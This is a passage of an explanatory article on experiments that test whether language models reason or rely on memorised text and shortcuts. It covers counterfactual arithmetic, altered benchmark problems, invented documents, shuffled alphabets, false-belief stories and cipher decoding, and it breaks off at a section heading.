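# Experiments that test whether language models reason or only predict text

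## The rival hypotheses and how a test can separate them

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of writing, and the models now answer questions, write software and solve open problems in mathematics. Since about 2020 researchers have argued over how they do this. A model that solves a logic puzzle may have worked through it, or may only have produced the sort of text that tends to follow such puzzles. The argument was largely philosophical at first, but researchers now run experiments in which they alter problems, read and edit the models' internal activity, change the intermediate steps the models write out, and train small models on data whose full contents they know.

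### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers work in two steps, as Beckmann and Queloz explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" in a passage about water, mud and fish comes to represent a riverbank. The second step combines the information gathered at a single token position and adds associated facts from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A hidden state is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. If a model computes an intermediate result without writing it down, the result must be somewhere in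 the hidden states.

After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose "The best pet is a" had only three possible continuations, and "dog" scored 2, "cat" 1 and "fish" 0. Their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

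In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives real text and a penalty for each prediction, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the toy case, the penalty is 0.41 if the next token is "dog" and 2.41 if it is "fish". An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody programs in grammar or arithmetic. The model learns what it does of them because this makes the next token easier to predict.

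Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are trained further to write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before they answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the usual method as training on selected examples of written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing a chain of thought also lets the model do more computation before it answers. A transformer that must answer immediately gets only one pass through its layers, which is too little for many problems that require sequential steps. Each token it writes before the answer adds another pass.

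All these systems predict tokens, but that describes their pretraining goal and the form of their output, while "it reasons" is a claim about the process that produces the output. To complete "347 + 255 =" correctly, a model has to assign a high probability to 602, and the same probability gives the same training loss whether the model remembers the sum or calculates it. After reinforcement learning, predicting tokens no longer describes the training goal, since the reward depends on reaching the right answer.

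Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point against what they call the deflationary view, that a language model is a very large n-gram model, a program that counts how often sequences of words occur and continues them accordingly. At the extreme, a language model would resemble "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant table. An n-gram model and Blockhead would both predict tokens, but so would a calculator that printed its results as text.

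### Where the dispute began

The best-known argument that learning to predict text cannot produce understanding is a thought experiment about an octopus in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply has followed similar messages before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

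The argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use words to convey. Under this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The octopus has only ever had access to expressions, so hearing more of them will not give it the intents. Bender and Koller argue similarly that a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any examples of inputs and outputs, has no information about what running a program does. They concede that real code collections contain tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial access to meaning.

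The octopus argument is about meaning, and it settles less about reasoning than people often suppose. An octopus that overheard enough sums might learn to carry digits without learning what the word "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller doubted that it could learn arithmetic either. They prompted GPT-2, a model from 2019, with "Three plus five equals" five times, never got eight, and judged the problem beyond any pure language model. Later models add far larger numbers, so that forecast was wrong, but the argument about intent does not depend on it.

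They also cited a kind of experiment that has held up better. BERT, an early Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Niven and Kao then added a negated copy of each problem, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. BERT had scored well by using a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the process the test is meant to measure.

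*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) popularized the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argue that readers find the result coherent because people cannot help reading intentions into language. This description combines several claims that need separate treatment. Experiments on reasoning mostly do not address whether a model has communicative intent. The paper also denies that a language model has any model of the world, and researchers can look for one in its hidden states. To test whether the output is stitched-together training text, they can give the model problems that the training text did not contain.

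In mid-2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found nobody who denied that reasoning models produce significant and correct results. One such result was an OpenAI model's solution that May of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would, while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks "approximate retrieval" from the training data is a better description. A proof that nobody had written before cannot have been copied whole from the training text, so results like this rule out the crudest sceptical view, that models only copy. Researchers still disagree about how far the process is from copying.

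### Three hypotheses in place of a slogan

A model can both reason and predict text, so it is better to test how a given model gets its answers on a given task than to test which of the two it does, allowing for three possibilities.

*Lookup* means the model retrieves the answer because the same or nearly the same text was in its training data. *Heuristics* means the model answers using surface cues or partial rules that usually work but do not follow the problem's structure. *Structured computation* means the model represents the relevant intermediate quantities and combines them in steps that also work on new cases.

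Take 347 + 255. By the school method, 7 + 5 makes 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Then 4 + 5 + 1 makes 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, and 3 + 2 + 1 makes 6. The answer is 602. In their pure forms the hypotheses make different predictions about a model that gets such sums right:

| | Lookup | Heuristics | Structured computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sums absent from the training data | Near zero | Good where the partial rules suffice, worse where one carry sets off another | About as good as on familiar sums |
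| Typical errors | Unrelated numbers, or the answer to a similar sum | Right last digit, roughly right size, wrong digit in the middle | Rare; a lost carry leaves the answer off by exactly 10 or 100 |
| Hidden states | The identity of the sum and its stored answer | Rough size, last digit, other partial cues | Digit sums and carries, or quantities that do the same job |
| Effect of changing the first carry from 1 to 0 | No orderly change | One digit changes alone, giving 692 | The change runs through the later steps, giving 592 |

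The last row is the most demanding. Without the first carry, the tens add up to 9 and produce no second carry, so the hundreds digit must also drop. A model with separate tricks for separate digits would not be expected to make both changes together. Accuracy on new sums is far easier to measure, but researchers need some assurance that the sums are new. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and outsiders rarely know which of them a commercial model was trained on. Evidence from hidden states can mislead because a probe, the small classifier that researchers train to read them, may compute the carry from the digits itself.

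Real models do not always fit one of the rival hypotheses neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe how interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the way Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the total at somewhere near 92. Others, running at the same time, compute its ending, one as 95 and another as 5. Combined, these results give 95. This process does not resemble the method taught in school, so a researcher who searched only for a carried 1 might find nothing and report that the model does not really add.

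It is a mistake to treat any departure from the human way of doing a task as a sign that the competence is not genuine. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and ask instead whether the strategy is general. An unfamiliar algorithm that works for all sums is general, whereas a giant table of memorised sums fails on the first sum it doesn't contain. By that standard, a set of parallel mechanisms counts as structured computation to the extent that it gives right answers across the whole range of sums, and as heuristics to the extent that it fails on some of them. The editing test still works when the model's method differs from the human one, as long as the researcher edits the quantities the model actually uses.

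### How much a result should count

A result favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made the result more probable than the second did. The measure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | hypothesis 1) / P(result | hypothesis 2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes a standard test whose questions have been on the internet for years. It would pass with probability 0.9 if it used structured computation, and with probability 0.6 if it relied on lookup, since it may well have seen the questions. If it passes, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and someone who began at even odds should now put structured computation at 60 percent. Researchers then alter the questions so that memorised answers no longer fit. This makes the test slightly harder even with structured computation, so the probability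 of a pass falls to 0.85, but under lookup it falls to 0.05. A pass on the altered test gives a ratio of 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. Someone who began at even odds should then put structured computation at 94 percent, and a sceptic who began at ten to one against should put it at 63 percent.

The second test provides stronger evidence only because lookup would probably have failed it. How hard or impressive the questions are matters only if it changes those two probabilities.

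A ratio compares two particular hypotheses. Suppose a good set of heuristics would pass the altered test with probability 0.7. Then the pass that gave a ratio of 17 against lookup gives only 0.85 / 0.7, or about 1.2, against heuristics. In much of the disagreement in this field, one side points to a result that rules out memorisation, and the other correctly replies that it never proposed memorisation.

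Adding more standard tests also helps less than one might hope. Ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 58 if the tests were independent. But if the training data contained one popular test, they probably contained the others, so the tenth pass adds very little to the first.

### What a score measures

The same calculation applies to failures. With the numbers above, failing the altered test favours lookup by 0.95 / 0.15, or about 6 to 1. This assumes that a model capable of structured computation would nearly always pass, but it might fail for many reasons.

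Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define both without reference to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a competent student panics and does badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost exclusively in cases of good performance without competence.

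Hu and Frank wanted to know whether models are sensitive to English grammar. They could ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply with 1 or 2. Or they could check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences, which is a different skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, similarly, in false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief, a model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right completion the higher probability.

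*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests, as a general rule, treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This suits grammar better than multi-step problems, where the probabilities may not help much until the model has written out some working. On those problems, the obstacle is often the amount of computation available to the model. The same model can fail a problem with a short chain of thought and solve it with a longer one.

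Extra task demands could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the extra demand actually lower performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability under test. The first requirement can be tested by experiment. If the answer format caused a failure, a different format should raise the score. A real demand also makes a failure weaker evidence for lookup. If a competent model would pass the altered test only half the time, a failure favours lookup by less than 2 to 1.

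A related problem is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this construct validity, where the construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were abilities. A score can misrepresent ability if test items appeared in the training data, which is called contamination, or if the answer key is wrong. Combining many benchmarks does not necessarily fix this. When Kearns used psychologists' method for finding common factors in people's test scores on a large collection of benchmark scores, the main factor was a proxy for model size.

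Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, also warns that a test can cover too little of the construct. He starts from a theory of human abilities in which reasoning includes continuing sequences, drawing deductions and planning, and has expected relations to memory and other capacities, so no single task can represent it. He wants researchers to map out these parts and relations, which form a nomological network, before they write any questions. He rejects psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the score. He thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced mechanisms only for narrow behaviours such as addition.

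He is probably right about reasoning in general. For a narrow task, though, the causal question is reasonable, and it is the question the three hypotheses are about. Narrowing the question this way means that an answer for addition does not carry over to syllogisms.

The names researchers give to programs and benchmarks can mislead. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized "wishful mnemonics", in which a programmer labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and so assumes what needs to be shown. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which machines had outscored people without coming close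 to general language understanding. The same objection applies to "reasoning model", which names a training method, and "chain of thought", which names a stretch of text. Neither name is evidence about what happens in the model's hidden states.

### Degrees of understanding

Even with good tests, the answer may not be yes or no. Beckmann and Queloz propose a three-level scale, with each level tied to something researchers can look for inside a model.

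The lowest level is conceptual understanding. A model has it when different representations of one thing, such as the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, activate the same feature, a direction in the hidden states that stands for the bridge. The feature should respond to little else, and the model's output should depend on it. The next level is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects features into facts (the bridge is in San Francisco) or tracks a changing situation, such as the position in a board game. The highest level, principled understanding, requires a compact procedure that generates the facts, so that the model doesn't need to store them one by one. The main example is a small transformer that learned addition on a circle, as on a clock face, and then solved sums its developers had kept out of its training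 data.

Lookup reaches none of these levels. Heuristics can use sound concepts, so a model might reach the first or second level and still fail the carry test. Structured computation corresponds roughly to the third. Bender and Koller could accept all of these findings and still decline to call the result "understanding", since no level requires a link to communicative intent. That part of the disagreement is about a definition, so more experiments will not resolve it. The tests described here also do not measure consciousness. They examine which quantities a system represents and how it uses them, which is why a pocket calculator can pass the carry test.

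Beckmann and Queloz point out that a single model runs many mechanisms at once, from verbatim recall upwards, which complicates every experiment of this kind. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit, a small group of cooperating components, that handles logical form correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions than one about apples and edible fruits, because mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content outweighed the circuit. A model that gets the first argument wrong may therefore still have the logical circuit, and one that gets the fruit version right may not have used it.

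## Changing a familiar problem

Many experiments alter familiar problems so that memorised answers are no longer correct. Researchers take a task that models do well on, write a second version that needs the same reasoning but has a different answer, and compare accuracy on the two. Because each altered problem is compared with its own original, differences in difficulty between problems mostly cancel out.

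The kinds of errors matter as well as the size of the drop in accuracy, since a model that relies on lookup should often answer the changed problem with the answer to the original. A model that uses structured computation should show no drop if the two versions are equally hard, and most arguments in this area are about whether they are.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks by changing a rule that people normally take for granted. In the simplest one, a model adds two-digit numbers in base 9. In base 10, 47 + 25 is 72, because 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one ten to carry and 2 left over. In base 9, twelve is one nine to carry and 3 left over, so the answer is 73. The procedure is the same, but a model that had only memorised the familiar sum would answer 72.

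When told to work step by step, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 98.2 percent of the base-10 sums right and 38.6 percent of the base-9 sums. It might have ignored or misunderstood the instruction to use base 9, so Wu and colleagues also asked it which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these questions right, so it could usually apply the rule when counting but often failed to apply it when adding.

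GPT-4 also did worse at working out what short programs return when Python was replaced with an invented language that differs only in numbering list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy fell from 73.5 to 24.8 percent. In chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50 percent.

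An early version of Anthropic's Claude scored 98.7 percent on sums in base 10 and 0.9 percent in base 9, almost exactly the result expected from pure lookup, although it also failed half of the comprehension checks. GPT-4 scored 38.6 percent in base 9, which is too high for pure lookup. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

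Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder, because sums in it have more digits on average. They suppose that people could cope given enough time, but did not test this. When they put worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 67 percent with two examples and 88.4 percent with sixteen, while accuracy in base 10 stayed near 100 percent. This rise is at least as informative as the remaining gap that Wu and colleagues emphasise. Sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to carry out some more general procedure that the original prompt had not brought out.

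Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, tested newer models and argued that tasks like these are too easy in one respect, because the prompt states everything the model needs and the model only has to apply the new rule. In their own problems, the model must first work out a hidden value. Suppose a program takes a number *x* and a hidden number *r*, and returns *x* + *r* if *r* is at least 5 and *x* × *r* otherwise. Given that it returned 6 with *x* = 2, the model must say what it would have returned with *x* = 10. The hidden number must be 3, because 2 × 3 = 6. Adding 4 to 2 also makes 6, but 4 is too small for the addition rule. The answer is therefore 10 × 3 = 30.

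Models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet did well when the prompt revealed the hidden number, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 40 percent when they had to infer it. The two versions are not a matched pair in the earlier sense, because the second has an extra step. The drop is good evidence that these models were weak at working backwards from a result, but poor evidence for lookup, since the programs in both versions were new.

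### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

The best-known experiment of this kind changes the details of problems but keeps the rules the same. GSM8K is a popular collection of grade-school arithmetic problems told as short stories. It has been public since 2021, so models may well have trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each, then tested 25 models on them.

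They also made a version with an extra clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Percent correct | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
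|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The small drops in the third column and the large ones in the fourth need separate explanations.

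Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that chance and harder arithmetic could account for much of what happens with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated it as a sign of fragile reasoning that a model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to another. But some variation is inevitable if a model ever makes slips. If it answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

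√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For Phi-3.5-mini, with *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.82, this gives 3.8, and the observed figure was 3.4. The score on the original 100 problems also varies by chance, so a drop of a few points is hard to interpret.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template is based on a problem with 62 toys, but it draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models make addition mistakes. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6 percent of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. But the same method gives a difference of less than one point for Llama 3 8B, and the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates.

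In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic errors cannot explain the whole drop. They checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out and found that 98.3 percent were correct on the new problems, against 98.9 percent on GSM8K. If a typical problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about two points, but the score fell by eight. They also objected to treating a reasoner's success on a problem as a matter of chance. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the characters are called, and Gemma 2 9B did not. But they accepted that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

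Their reply shows that Gemma 2 9B is not an ideal reasoner. But a model that followed the right steps with occasional lapses would not be ideal either, so the reply does little to settle whether Gemma uses heuristics or structured computation. GPT-4o did as well on thousands of newly generated questions as on the famous ones, which is strong evidence that it was not recalling memorized answers to problems of this type.

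The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, but it may have made the questions ambiguous. Arithmetic problems rarely include details for no reason, so a reader could take the remark that some kiwis were small as a hint to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this explanation. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with the added clause, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem whose added clause might reasonably affect the answer, which left 117. For example, it removed a problem in which an item had been on sale at a different price the month before, and kept one in which four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls.

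The drop on the unfiltered problems was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. Better models cannot fully explain the smaller drop, because this test used the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A clause that one language model judges irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore, so the filter may favour easier problems. The judgements also varied between models. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the problems, while Opus, as a second auditor, would have kept 36 percent, although the drops vanished with either selection. Ambiguity probably explains most of the drop, but not every 2024 error. In one problem, o1-preview took 10 percent off a shopping bill because prices had been 10 percent lower the year before, although the question asked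 what the customer should pay now.

### Removing the remembered answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a change that works in any subject. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model can no longer pick out a phrase it associates with the question, and has to reject all the other options. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10 and 93 percent relative to the original score, so a fall from 84 to 58 percent correct counts as 31 percent.

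An earlier version of the work, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the scores for each model. On the English questions of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66 to 9 percent correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 40. Scores fell less for models trained to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 89 to 65, and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 72 to 60.

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a model that scores 9 percent must be avoiding the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that it has learned from existing exams that "none of the others" is usually wrong. It is fair to count this shortcut against the model, but it could also lower the score of a model that knew the subject well, so the drop does not measure reliance on memory alone. Replacing a *wrong* option with the same phrase would help to show how strongly the model avoids it. The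 altered questions are also harder, since ruling out three wrong answers generally takes more knowledge than recognising one right answer.

The same experiment includes a better comparison for detecting memorisation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same change to 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. The average drop was 50 percent on these questions and 57 percent on MMLU. A tendency to avoid the phrase should lower scores equally on both sets, so the larger drop on the public questions may come from contamination. It may also come from the subject matter, because MMLU includes professional and graduate-level questions.

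A milder change is to reword the questions and leave the answer options unchanged. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions, and six models' scores fell by 5 to 7 points on average. That average is weak evidence, because GPT-4o gained 9 points on one set of rewordings, and DeepSeek-R1's score of only 29 percent on the original questions looks more like a scoring error than a measure of its ability.

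### Real and invented documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed familiar facts without giving the model a strange rule or an unusual answer format. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They wrote rules to keep each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still add up to the stated number of casualties and people have realistic lifespans. A question that requires subtracting one date from another still requires it in the invented versions.

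All nine models did worse on the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, their scores fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of them, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent over all questions, which nearly doubled its error rate.

The wrong answers are more informative than the drop. A model that ignored the document and recalled the fact should have given the real-world answer, but Tighidet and colleagues found that this happened in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the failures on reasoning questions. The models were also right about most of the invented documents, which they cannot have seen before. Both findings are strong evidence against the idea that the models were only looking up memorized answers.

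Familiar content still helps, but the help may come before any reasoning starts. Some of the questions only require the model to find a fact stated in the document. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning questions, so its difficulty may lie in reading a text full of unknown names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on simple extraction, a drop that was not statistically significant, so reasoning could explain more of its loss.

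Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the document became wholly fictitious. Unlike an article about a wholly invented space programme, a half-changed article about Apollo contradicts things the model has learned. Increasing reasoning effort did not remove the accuracy gap between real and invented documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest, though the change between settings was not significant.

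### Altered alphabets

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy problems, including letter strings like these. They took this as evidence that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

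Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the models' training text. They gave people and GPT models similar problems in shuffled alphabets. For example, if the alphabet begins *g, k, a, t, m, r* and *gkat* changes to *gkam*, then *katm* should change to *katr*. People continued to do well, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was much less general than people's.

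Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled problems also test counting. To move along an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to count positions, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did.

This defence meets the two conditions that Millière and Rathkopf set for blaming a failure on an extra demand. Removing the demand raised the score, and counting positions is a different ability from seeing an analogy. The human comparison still favours Lewis and Mitchell in one respect, because people managed the shuffled alphabets without a computer. This matters if the claim was that GPT-4 can solve the whole problem unaided, but not if the claim was only that it can find the analogy.

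### Altered stories about beliefs

A similar exchange took place over false-belief stories. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in 2023 that recent GPT models could solve them. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman of Harvard then made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate.

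The version Kosinski published in 2024 had stricter controls. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on eight versions of the story, including several in which the character's belief is true. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks. It probably didn't do so by always answering with the label, but a model could use other cues.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, identified one of them. In their 192 short passages, someone moves an object from one place to another, and a second character either sees this or does not. The passage then breaks off at a sentence such as "Dave looks for the book in the" or "Dave thinks the book is in the". The measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

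log₂(p(start) / p(end))

It should be positive if Dave missed the move and negative if he saw it.

The researchers ran the passages on Olmo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public copies saved at many points during training. After the main stage of pretraining, only the two larger Olmo 2 models did better than chance on the false-belief passages, and only when the last sentence contained a word like "thinks". Without it they did worse than chance. The same word also pushed the models towards the old location when Dave had watched the move, probably because writers often use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken. If the test had contained only false-belief stories with "thinks" in the final sentence, this shortcut would have looked like an understanding of other minds.

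Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. The largest model, Olmo 2 13B, which has 13 billion weights, leaned more towards the wrong place when the other character had missed the move, so it did not fully separate what the two characters knew. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved its answers to the false-belief passages that lacked the helpful verb "thinks". The model is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence about theirs.

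## Varying how common or how new a problem is

Researchers can also treat familiarity as a scale, from tasks that are common online to problems nobody has solved. Accuracy should fall steeply along this scale if a model relies on lookup, moderately if it uses heuristics, and only slightly if it uses structured computation.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate how common a problem is in it. Unusual problems also tend to be harder, so part of any drop in accuracy may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

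### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict where language models would fail by considering the task they are trained on. Because that task is predicting the next word of internet text, they expected the models to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference, such as reversing a list of words.

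Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has to recover a message from a coded version of it. The best output is the message with the highest value of

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is the chance that this message would produce this code, and the second is how common the message is as text. A simple cipher has only one correct decoding, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every wrong message, and it doesn't matter how common the messages are. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect. It may put the first factor slightly above zero for some wrong messages, and then how common those messages are affects the result.

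Suppose a model, going by the letters alone, favours the correct message over a single rival by 4 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). If the two messages are equally common as text, the correct one has a probability of 80 percent. If the correct message is ten times as common, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or 98 percent. If the rival is ten times as common, the odds fall to 4 to 10, or 29 percent. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

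One experiment used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". People on internet forums use this version, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no more complicated, but it appears about 60 times less often in internet text.

The probable messages were sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to make improbable messages, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of the probable rot-13 messages and 13 percent of the improbable ones. Poor spelling does not explain the errors, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of words correctly in a separate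 test.

GPT-4 also did better with a common cipher than with a less common one. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When the same sentence was in a cipher with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but almost entirely wrong. In arithmetic, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

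GPT-4 may have decoded the messages by looking up individual words. It probably wasn't looking up whole messages, since it is very unlikely that anyone had posted those shuffled sentences in rot-13. But any large collection of rot-13 text will contain "gur", the coded form of "the", many times, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that the coded form of "time" is more likely to have been in GPT-4's training data than that of "emit". Memorized words would help explain why its skill with one shift did not carry over to others. Looking up words would count as a heuristic, because it works on most ordinary messages without following the rule that defines the cipher.

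Models decode ciphers more accurately when the answer is probable text, but this is weaker evidence against structured computation than their higher accuracy on common ciphers. A model that usually shifted each letter correctly, and favoured plausible text where it was unsure, would also do better on news sentences than on shuffled ones. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer without special prompting, and they claim only that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that it cannot do them.

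### The same tests on a reasoning model

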